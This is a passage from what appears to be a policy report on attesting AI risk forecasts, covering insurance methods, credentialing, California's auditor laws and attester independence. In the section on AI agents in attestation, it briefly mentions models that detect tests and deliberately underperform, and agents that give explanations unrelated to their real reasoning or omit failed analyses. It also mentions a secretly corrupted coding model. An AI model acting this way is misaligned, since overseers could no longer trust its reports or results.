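Developers have reasons to refuse to share data. techUK (2026), a British trade association, says the threat of lawsuits made companies reluctant to share information about data breaches, and that cyber insurers often sent lawyers to an incident before technical staff. Participants in the AI workshop therefore suggested *safe harbours*, which would protect people from legal consequences if they disclosed a risk in good faith. They also suggested a neutral body to collect reports, citing the Aviation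 Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to report directly to their regulator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* goes further and proposes combining public reports of incidents and near misses with insurers' private claims data in a standard format.

The workshop also favoured *tiered disclosure*, in which the public sees general findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. Florida's hurricane reviewers already work this way, seeing everything while the public sees a redacted version. Workshop participants thought sharing a risk model's structure was often more useful than sharing its numbers. That may be true for a regulator comparing two developers, but an attester needs the numbers, especially the doubling time.

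### Asking insurers about imagined disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose using scenarios to produce the missing data on harm, copying the *data calls* of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and has insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and release malware against a large cloud provider at about the same time. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and how quickly insurers should assume that cloud service returns.

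Data calls began in 2016 and became compulsory for all but small insurers in 2017. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. A similar exercise for AI would be cheap and could start soon. It would also give insurers practice at estimating losses that have not yet occurred.

For an attester, the main limitation of data calls is that they collect information on losses and not on probabilities. An AI data call could show what a week-long hospital shutdown would cost, but it would not help anyone decide whether the chance of one is 1% or 5%. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI disasters might spread much further than a terrorist attack and trigger one another. They reply that people also thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and terrorism insurance is now a thriving industry. But under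 the programme, the federal government pays most of the losses above a certain level. The industry's success may show that insurers can cover a risk they cannot price if someone else bears the largest losses.

*Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), also requires probabilities. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An agency would write a detailed story about an AI disaster, and underwriters would estimate how likely it was to happen within a given period and how large the loss would be. The agency would combine their estimates with any real events, publish the result and write another story. For example, an estimated 1 in 500 chance per year of a $50 billion loss would add $100 million to the expected yearly loss.

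The aim is to overcome what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The published stories could help an attester by providing an independent list to compare with the developer's own. A developer that had left out several of them would need to explain why. However, nobody would know how many disasters were missing from both lists.

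The probability estimates are less convincing. Each added detail makes a story's cost easier to estimate but makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written. The chance that a bomb goes off on a particular street corner is practically zero, so underwriters would have to estimate the chance of something *like* the story, and two underwriters could disagree widely about what counts as similar. They would also have no more data on AI than anyone else. *Dark Speculation* uses a mathematical model to show that the process can do better than relying on past events alone, but the result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are informative.

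### Prices from catastrophe bonds

Markets might supply a probability if investors had money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue *catastrophe bonds*, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high yearly payment from the developer. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, some or all of their money goes toward paying for the damage.

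The yearly payment is the expected loss plus a reward for taking the risk, which has historically been about two to five times the expected loss. For AI, the proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a reward of four to six times that, so investors would receive 10% to 14% a year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

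The 2% is an assumption, so these figures are no evidence about the risk. A real market price would be better evidence, but still hard to interpret. Suppose investors demanded 12% a year to cover their expected loss plus a reward for taking the risk. They would expect to lose 4% a year if the reward was twice the expected loss, but only 2% if it was five times. An attester would need to know the size of the reward to tell which. Investors would also need information about the risk, and AI Frontiers suggests an index built partly on the work of evaluators such as METR. An attester who relied on METR's findings and then cited the bond price as confirmation might be counting the same evidence twice.

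According to the proposal, a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the conditions for a payout, or that they disliked a bond likely to lose money when their technology shares were also falling. Changes in price might be more useful than the price itself. If the payment investors demanded doubled in a week, an attester would have good reason to reopen an opinion signed the month before.

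### The actuaries' reply

An actuary might find much of this too pessimistic, because actuaries have long worked with thin data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that when loss records are sparse or misleading, insurers either model how losses come about, which usually costs more than analysing past claims, or sell a small amount of cover and wait for claims to arrive. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) builds such a model for AI agents, which have no systematic claims history. It uses figures from cyber claims to check the size of losses but not their frequency, and presents its results as stress tests rather than final insurance rates.

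Actuaries' standard tool for a short record is *credibility theory*, which combines a client's own experience with that of a broader group. The estimate is *Z* × (own experience) + (1 − *Z*) × (group average). In a common version, *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the amount of the client's own data. The constant *k* is large if individual results vary a lot by chance, and small if the underlying differences between group members are large. A driver with two years of claims history therefore pays close to the average premium, while a bus company with thousands of vehicles pays a premium based mostly on its own record.

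An attester could use credibility theory to decide how much weight to give the invented developer's own six-month doubling time, which comes from six models, against METR's industry figure of 131 days, or 4.3 months. The forecast fails if the combined estimate is below about 4.9 months. If *k* is 6, each figure gets half the weight, the estimate is about 5.15 months, and the forecast holds. If *k* is 12, the developer's figure gets one third of the weight, the estimate is about 4.87 months, and the forecast fails. Actuaries can estimate *k* for drivers from millions of policies. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so an attester would have to choose *k* largely by judgement, though the formula would make that judgement visible.

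Bayesian methods can also give an answer when no catastrophe has happened, because they start with a prior probability and revise it as evidence comes in. When there is little evidence, though, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Suppose one attester starts with an average estimate of 1 in 100 per model-year and another with 1 in 10,000. If each uses a beta prior (with parameters 1 and 99, or 1 and 9,999), 200 model-years without a catastrophe bring their estimates to 1 in 300 and 1 in 10,200, which still differ by a factor of 34. After 30,000 independent model-years without a catastrophe, the estimates would differ by a factor of only about 1.3. An attester can check a calculation like this, but the opinion should state the prior next to the result.

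Catastrophe models are the most promising way to forecast events outside the historical record. *Forecasting What Has Never Happened* (Nguyen and Orfanos, 2026) contrasts them with credibility theory, which assumes that the future will look like a weighted average of the past. A model based on physics can simulate a hurricane stronger than any on record. AI weather models, which learn from past weather, do worse at this. When researchers removed all Category 3 to 5 storms from one model's training data, it could not forecast a Category 5 storm. When they removed strong storms only from the Atlantic, it forecast strong Atlantic storms much better, because it had learned from those in the Pacific.

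Loss data from one field can inform estimates in another if the mechanism is the same. A hospital that loses its computers for a week loses about the same amount whether a person or an AI wrote the malware, so decades of claims can inform that part of an estimate. An interviewee in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Insurance for AI?* similarly says that a company's exposures may not change when it automates, but the source of the risk does. An attester has no data from an earlier field, and no physical theory, with which to estimate the chance that next year's model will do something nobody asked for.

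### A source that changes every few months

Insurers' methods also require a risk to stay stable long enough to collect data on it. Suppose 50 similar AI models are in use and developers replace each of them after six months. That gives 25 model-years of data, and even with no catastrophes, the upper bound on the risk is still about 11% a year. The count starts again with the next generation. Credibility theory would then give almost all the weight to the group average. That is a sensible starting point for a new driver, but the average for AI models comes from older and weaker ones, so it is probably too low for a new model.

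Cyber insurance shows that a longer record may not fix this. techUK reports that even after 15 to 20 years of data, past incidents have limited value for predicting new ones because the threats change so fast. Leading cyber insurers now also scan their clients' systems for weaknesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly proposes supplementing claims data with test results and records of use, and revising prices much more often than once a year. That should work for frequent, small losses, such as those from a customer-service agent that gives the wrong refunds, where a few weeks of use could produce hundreds of claims. So the actuaries' reply holds for those losses and for the cost of familiar kinds of damage, but not for the frequency of catastrophes, because there are no claims on which to base the revisions.

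Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, reaches much the same conclusion. In its example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies and expects about 200 ordinary claims a year, which it can price from its own records. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If someone secretly corrupted the model behind it, all 4,000 could claim up to $2 million each, or $8 billion in total, and there are no records from which to estimate the chance of this. Gen Re's solution is to cap what the policy pays for this kind of event. With a cap of $100,000 per customer, the insurer can lose at most $400 million, however likely the event is.

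An insurer whose payouts are capped has less need for an attested probability. Its customers would have to bear any damage above the cap themselves. They might value an attestation more than the insurer does, but they are also less able to question the attester about what it covers.

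## Who is qualified to sign

Customers who cannot question an attester have to rely on what they know about that person. They might look for subject expertise, such as knowing how researchers measure a time horizon and why the measurement can go wrong. They might also look for forecasting skill, shown by a record of probabilities that matched what later happened. A *credential* is an organisation's confirmation that a person has met its requirements, usually by passing examinations. A *licence* is the state's permission to do the work, which the state can take away.

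| Possible attester | Knows AI | Proven forecaster | Credential | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR researcher | Yes | Too few forecasts have come due | None for this work | None |
| Superforecaster | Not usually | Yes, mostly on geopolitics | An informal title | None |
| Certified public accountant | Not usually | No | Yes | Yes, for auditing accounts |
| Pension actuary | Not usually | Seldom measured | Yes | For some pension work |

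Nobody in the table has all four for AI forecasts. A team could cover more of them, as in Florida, where an expert in each of six disciplines certifies part of a hurricane model.

### What a profession supplies

American actuaries spend years passing exams in probability, finance and insurance, but exams alone do not qualify them to sign actuarial opinions. The American Academy of Actuaries also requires signers to have three years of responsible experience and to complete 30 hours of further education a year. Some opinions have extra requirements. To sign the yearly opinion on an insurer's reserves (the money it holds for future claims), an actuary needs three years of relevant experience, reviewed by someone already qualified to sign, so an actuary who has worked only on pensions would need to gain that experience before signing for a car insurer.

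The actuarial profession also sets standards for how its members do the work, such as ASOP No. 27. If a member does this work badly, a disciplinary board can investigate and recommend that the member's professional body reprimand, suspend or expel them.

*Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026), a preprint on actuaries' use of AI, describes the same three elements behind actuarial signatures in several countries: a named person, a defined subject for the opinion, and penalties for that person. The law requires a named person because, when many people contribute to a piece of work, each can blame the others.

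AI forecasting has no professional body that can bar people from signing reviews. If METR published a careless review, its reputation would suffer, but the reviewers would not lose a licence to sign another one.

Actuaries qualify to sign one kind of opinion at a time, and the same system would suit AI forecasts. Someone who can check the invented developer's starting value may not know whether its chip orders are enough for 2027, and neither skill helps much with estimating how many criminal groups want to attack hospitals. An attester could qualify separately for measurements of existing models, forecasts of capability and estimates of harm.

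Belonging to a profession does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Actuarial examinations test whether candidates understand the methods, not whether their predictions come true. Social Security's actuaries have the relevant credentials, yet the programme's expected depletion date moved from 2057 to 2034.

### Whether experts forecast well

An attester does not have to make forecasts, but has to tell a plausible doubling time from an implausible one, so it matters whether people who know a subject are better at predicting it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found little evidence that they are in politics. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on predictions he collected from 284 experts over about two decades. Overall, the experts did worse than simple rules such as extending the current trend, and those forecasting within their own speciality did no better than well-read outsiders.

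Some people forecast consistently well. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored. Later research found that they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

Superforecasters have predicted AI progress less accurately than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked both groups about three AI benchmarks and about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the institute compared the forecasts with the results. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to progress at least as fast as what occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. AI systems achieved the gold medal by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

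A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. Lower scores are better. On the gold medal, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

This is weak evidence for preferring experts. All four questions depended on the same surprise, the speed of AI progress after 2022, so they count for less than four independent tests. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, which covered many subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear link between people's short-run accuracy and how much long-run danger they expected. The groups' records on 2025 therefore don't help anyone choose between their median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% for AI experts and 0.38%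 for superforecasters.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from the institute's later, larger panel of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the experts tended to expect slightly more progress. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists did not differ systematically from one another, so these results give no obvious reason to recruit attesters from one of these fields over the others.

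Individual experts disagreed widely, however. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put it above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Across the questions that measured uncertainty, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Two equally eminent attesters could therefore read the same file and reach opposite conclusions about what was reasonable.

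The experts may also have been wrong in the same direction. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Only 23% of the panel expected a score of at least 90%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. The forecast covered a different and easier set of problems, so the median now looks far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

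An error that the attester shares with the developer is more dangerous than a random one. The hypothetical developer claims that progress will be slow enough to keep its models under 167 hours. An attester who also expects slow progress will find that claim plausible and may not look hard for evidence against it. A second expert's review would help only if that expert did not share the expectation. A firm that attests AI forecasts should track the accuracy of its own predictions, and the people who check an opinion should include someone who has tended to expect faster progress.

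### California registers auditors

California has become the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, bars anyone not registered with the Government Operations Agency from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit in the state, starting on 1 January 2029. According to Mondaq, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

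This definition would not cover an opinion on a forecast unless a state law set requirements for the forecast's quality. An auditor who checked whether a developer had published the risk assessment required by California's SB 53 would need to register, but an attester who told an insurer that a six-month doubling time was reasonable apparently would not.

Registration also requires much less than an ordinary licence to practise. The auditor gives the agency its contact details, the laws it audits against, a description of its services, its written procedures, and any relevant certifications it holds, but does not have to pass an examination. Once registered, it must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. In each report, it must describe the scope, results and limitations of the audit, state whether the company followed its own safety standards, and include a signed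 and dated statement of compliance. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

The ten-year rule would be particularly useful for forecasts, because the file on a forecast for 2030 would still exist in 2030.

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs). To become one, an auditor has to show the agency that it is expert in assessing AI risks and in identifying measures and methods for assessing them. No company has to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says that it takes effect on 1 January and that the state will also bring together working groups to identify safety standards. The law is only 1,669 words long (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) and leaves most of the detail to the agency.

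In July, an earlier draft of the bill would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards" for AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), an IVO would have had to be able to verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. Verifying that a system will maintain that level requires a forecast. BSA, a software industry group, reports that amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state standards. The agency therefore has to decide who is expert enough to assess AI risks before the state has settled how those risks should be assessed.

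On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

The order also convened four outside experts to advise the state. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names them as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November and recommends making the voluntary scheme compulsory. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set safety standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.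 CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise.

Two of the report's other recommendations bear on forecasts. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which is some of the evidence an attester would want when examining the steady-trend assumption. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. A regulator with that power would have a reason to want attested forecasts of how soon a developer's AI will be able to do this. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

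### A federal bill about acceptable risk

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require a harder judgment from outsiders than AB 1405 does. An independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at what the bill calls acceptable levels, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. In September Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill.

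| | Status in late November 2026 | What the outsider judges | How the outsider qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Registers, with no examination |
| SB 813 | Law; voluntary | AI risks | Shows expertise, by criteria due in May 2027 |
| California's November report | Recommendations only | Whether developers meet state safety standards | Holds a licence that the state can revoke |
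| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Whether safety protocols keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Must be independent; the licensing body is an open question |

An auditor can check most compliance controls by reading records, but whether a protocol keeps risk acceptable depends on how capable the models become and how often people try to misuse them. An organisation judging this would need to forecast both for the next year, even if it didn't write the forecast down.

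The attesting organisation would also need to know what level of risk counts as acceptable. If a regulator set a limit of, say, 1% a year, the organisation would in effect be attesting an estimate of risk, and an outsider could examine its reasoning. Without a number, two qualified organisations could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts because one was more tolerant of risk. Technical training does not qualify an attester to decide how much catastrophic risk other people should accept, so legislators or a regulator should make that choice.

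### Accreditation without a licence

An industry can also create its own credentials before any law requires them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the leading AI developers. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as capability testing, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their accredited staff and their quality control. Unaccredited people could still help in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

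None of the proposed specialities is forecasting, which is understandable because the programme is for auditors of present systems and practices. But an attester of forecasts would need a forecasting speciality. It might cover how to examine a trend, obtain probabilities from experts, and tell whether a range is too narrow.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw auditors' accreditation. It could inspect an audit by, for example, having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

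That measure would suit forecasts, whose outcomes take years to arrive, but a plain percentage would overstate how consistent the attesters are. Suppose two attesters each approve 70% of forecasts and agree with each other 80% of the time. If they approved at random, they would still agree on 58% of forecasts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their agreement is therefore only about half of the possible improvement over chance ((80 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or 52%). Even perfect agreement would not show that they were right, as the shared error about FrontierMath suggests.

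The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

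The *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, favours working towards a certification or registration scheme for individual professionals. The department thought it was too early to accredit firms because the standards for judging them were still immature. It planned to convene a group of interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, then to set out the skills that AI assurance requires. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The government had earlier counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, but a firm that checks recruitment software for bias is not necessarily qualified to examine a forecast of an AI developer's next model.

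### The examination that hardly anyone took

Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998. The following year, the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society for computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. One of its concerns was that the field had no settled body of knowledge that could assure the public of an engineer's competence.

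The supporters went ahead, and in 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes America's engineering exams, introduced one for software engineers. By the time the council announced in 2018 that it would end the exam, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings. The last sitting was in April 2019.

The council stopped offering the examination because too few people took it. That does not prove the questions were bad, since software engineers probably had little to gain from taking it. An American civil engineer needs a licence to approve the plans for many public works, but most software engineers work for companies that can release software without a licensed engineer's signature. A credential for AI attesters could fail for the same reason. If no insurer, regulator or court asks for an attestation, few people will spend two years preparing to sign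 one.

AI attestation has one advantage over software engineering, where a compulsory licence would have disrupted an industry that needs millions of people. Society might need only a few hundred people to sign opinions on AI forecasts, and a single large insurer or a law like the FRONTIER Act could create enough demand to support them.

### Licensing now or waiting

A licence would give users a way to remove a bad attester, which reputation does not. At present a developer could hire an unknown consultant, publish the consultant's approval of its forecast, and hire someone else if the first one became notorious. If attesters needed a licence, the consultant would risk losing it. A complaints process would also create a public record of careless work, which every profession needs before it can define careful work.

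Waiting also has drawbacks. Even without a licensing law, the first few firms to enter the market will set the customary methods, and customers will get used to what those firms offer. Attesters will vary in how thorough they are, and users will have no easy way to tell which ones do thorough work.

One argument for waiting is that the field has no agreed body of knowledge. Candidates for an examination in January 2026 would probably have learned to use METR's time horizons. Within two months METR had corrected a mistake in how it calculated them, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anyone who had passed by memorising the January method would still have held a valid credential after that method became obsolete. Licensing boards also tend to defend the methods their members have learned, which could make it harder for critics like Fithian to change those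 methods.

There are few people to license. METR is examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its team at Anthropic has only six people. AI evaluation also needs a wide range of expertise. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the Center for Democracy and Technology calls in its guidelines for specialists in subjects from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. A strict licence would shrink this small supply further. The actuaries' rule that a new signatory must first work under a qualified one could not be applied at the start, because nobody is qualified yet. The initial licence holders would have to qualify on experience alone, and they would then control who was licensed after them.

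These objections apply mostly to testing what attesters know, and much less to rules about how they behave. A state could require anyone who sells opinions on AI forecasts to register, keep a file, state which methods they used, and publish the outcome of every forecast they approved. It could deregister those who lie or leave out unwelcome evidence. None of these duties depends on whether METR's curve or some other method is best. AB 1405 already imposes several of them on compliance auditors, so California could extend the law to forecasts first and add an examination once attesters had produced enough files to debate.

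The best test for a credential in this field would probably use old cases. Examiners could give candidates a developer's records up to some past date, hide everything that happened afterwards, and ask them which assumptions had enough support. Candidates would have to explain their reasons, because a guess can turn out right. They would also need cases they had never read about, and with only a handful of leading developers, there may be too few such cases for several years. The credential should expire quickly, perhaps after a year or two, so that holders have to keep up with new methods.

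### Signing work that an AI has done

An attester who signs in 2027 will probably have used AI agents to read the developer's records, rerun its calculations and draft the opinion. This would ease the shortage of qualified people, but the signer must still understand the work well enough to take responsibility for it. *Who Signs the Opinion?* proposes a framework for addressing this problem when actuaries use AI to estimate insurers' reserves. The preprint reports no experimental results and has not been peer reviewed, and its author builds and runs AI tools of this kind.

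Actuaries already rely on junior colleagues and have standards for doing so. According to the preprint, those standards depend on the unstated assumptions that a colleague can explain their judgements, makes familiar kinds of mistakes, and has professional duties. An AI agent has no professional duties. It can produce a persuasive explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, so the preprint says that reviewers should give such explanations no weight as evidence. It can also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as leaving out a failed analysis and producing a report that looks complete.

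The preprint sets three conditions for a meaningful signature. The first is *reproducibility*. Ordinary code, not the language model, must produce every number that matters, so that someone else can get exactly the same number from the same data. For the invented forecast, an attester should be able to recalculate the 20-hour starting value from the test records without using the AI agent.

This catches invented numbers but not mistakes of method, like the one in METR's January time horizons.

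*Traceability* means that the attester can find where in the work each important judgement was made. If the agent left two of the developer's models out of the trend, the record should show at which step it did so. The attester can then decide whether this was sensible without relying on the agent's stated reasons.

The last condition, *contestability*, is that the attester has enough time, skill and control to overrule the agent before the opinion goes out, and that any change carries through to the final result. This is the condition attesters are most likely to lose without noticing. An agent might examine the developer's files in an afternoon and make 60 judgements. A reviewer with one working day would have eight minutes for each, and a client who has seen how fast the agent works may not want to pay for a second day.

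A long run of good work makes the problem worse, because people check reliable machines less and less carefully. The preprint therefore recommends planting deliberate errors to see whether the reviewer finds them. The test needs a fair number of errors to be informative, since a reviewer with an 80% chance of finding each one still has about a one in nine chance of finding all ten in a batch.

How much the agent may do depends on how much of its work a person reviews. The preprint sorts AI use into five levels, from plain calculation at Level 0 to Level 4, where results go into use without anyone reviewing each one. It accepts Level 3, where the AI makes the judgements and a person reviews the finished work, only if all three conditions hold. It rules out Level 4 for important signed opinions, because the signer would be vouching for work that nobody had checked. An attester of AI forecasts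 should probably stop at Level 2, where a person decides each judgement before the work continues. Actuaries have some chance of spotting a strange set of reserves because they have long experience of normal ones, and nobody has comparable experience with AI forecasts.

The attester may also be using the client's own product. An actuary who examines an insurer with an AI tool uses a third company's software, but an attester who examined Anthropic's forecast with Claude would be relying on a model whose future abilities were the subject of the opinion. Some models can already detect tests and deliberately underperform, and an attester could not rule out that a model would assess evidence about itself too leniently. Using another developer's model would avoid this problem, but the client would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential plans. Running an open model on the attester's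 own computers would solve both problems, though that model might be less capable.

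## Independence, payment and liability

A client may choose its attester, pay the fee, and decide which records and employees the attester can see. These ordinary kinds of dependence matter at least as much as the more unusual kind that arises when an attester uses the client's model to examine the client's forecast.

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An attester has *independence in fact* if only the evidence influences their judgement. An attester has *independence in appearance* if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would have no good reason to suspect that anything else influenced it. Users can't observe what influences an attester's judgement, so they have to rely on appearance. This is why accountants' rules forbid auditors from taking a fee that depends on a favourable opinion, even though some auditors could take it and stay honest.

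Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, may be independent in fact without appearing so. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a fairly good sign of independence in fact, but a user might still wonder whether Goodfire would want to upset a company that may bid again. The White House accord doesn't help because, according to The National Law Review, it sets no independence standards and does not require companies to publish what their auditors find.

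### Who pays AI evaluators

METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for assessing the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). It says it does not accept fees from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donors fund most of its work. They gave $13.6 million in 2024, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

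Other evaluators take developers' money. In September Anthropic announced that it would bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work directly because the work was urgent. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need a fee from the developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to come back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, said to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". METR has acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims, partly to maintain good relations.

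Donors may have their own leanings. Many people who give to AI safety groups do so because they fear advanced AI, so a developer could suspect an evaluator of exaggerating the danger. Some future donors may also own shares in the companies under review. When Anthropic went public in November, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If some of them gave the proceeds to an evaluator, part of its income would come from people who still had a stake in Anthropic's success. A rule against fees therefore needs a matching rule about donations.

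### Shopping for a lenient attester

Suppose the invented developer wants a signature on its six-month doubling time. Five attesters would each give an honest opinion on the same records, but they differ in strictness. The longest doubling times they would accept are 4.3, 4.5, 4.8, 5.3 and 6.1 months, so only the last would sign. The developer would have a 20% chance of approval if a regulator assigned one of the five at random, but it would be certain of approval if it could approach them one by one and publish only the opinion it liked.

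If four attesters refuse to give a developer a clean opinion and a fifth agrees, the developer can show the insurer that opinion and not the four refusals. This misleads the insurer even if nobody has lied and the fifth attester is independent in fact, because the developer chose what to show.

Shopping for attesters can have a large effect on the whole market. Suppose developers bring these attesters 100 forecasts, half sound enough for all five to approve and half as weak as the invented developer's. With random assignment, the attesters approve the 50 sound forecasts and ten of the weak ones, so one signed forecast in six is weak. With shopping, all 100 are signed and half are weak, the same proportion as if nobody had checked. If the sound forecasts are spread evenly, the most lenient attester signs 60 and each of the others signs ten, a difference the stricter four would notice.

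Real developers have few attesters to choose from, and each attempt means showing secret plans to another outsider. But a developer can get much the same result by negotiating what one attester examines. OpenAI's November agreement with METR concentrates on misbehaviour in a single large training run. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. There can be good reasons to start small, but a user of the attestation would still want to know what the attester asked to see and didn't get.

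### The case for licensed competition

Supporters of IVOs want attesters to compete. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes one version. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

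One argument for having competing firms check AI is that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules for it, and that competition for customers would give the firms a reason to invent better and cheaper ways of checking it.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, supports a voluntary scheme in which participating developers would need certification from a licensed independent verification organization and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. Freedman believes this would separate technical findings from political choices. He told CNBC that government oversight is essential, because evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

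In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl predicts that IVOs would rubber-stamp even with licences. Scholl expects them to enforce the minimum that the government requires and to compete on speed and cost, because an IVO that did more would lose clients to less strict competitors.

His main comparison is with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If the agency hesitated to give its top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, as it would license IVOs. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened any agency's survival.

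Scholl also doubts that customers would insist on strict IVOs. Someone buying a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because they would bear the loss if it burned. But a company buying an AI model would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it might prefer a developer whose IVO interfered less.

The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment was one reason the ratings failed, but the agencies' models also gave too little weight to a possible nationwide fall in house prices. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. Scholl's comparison is strong evidence about incentives, but changing who pays would not correct an error that every attester shares.

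### Whether the remedies answer Scholl

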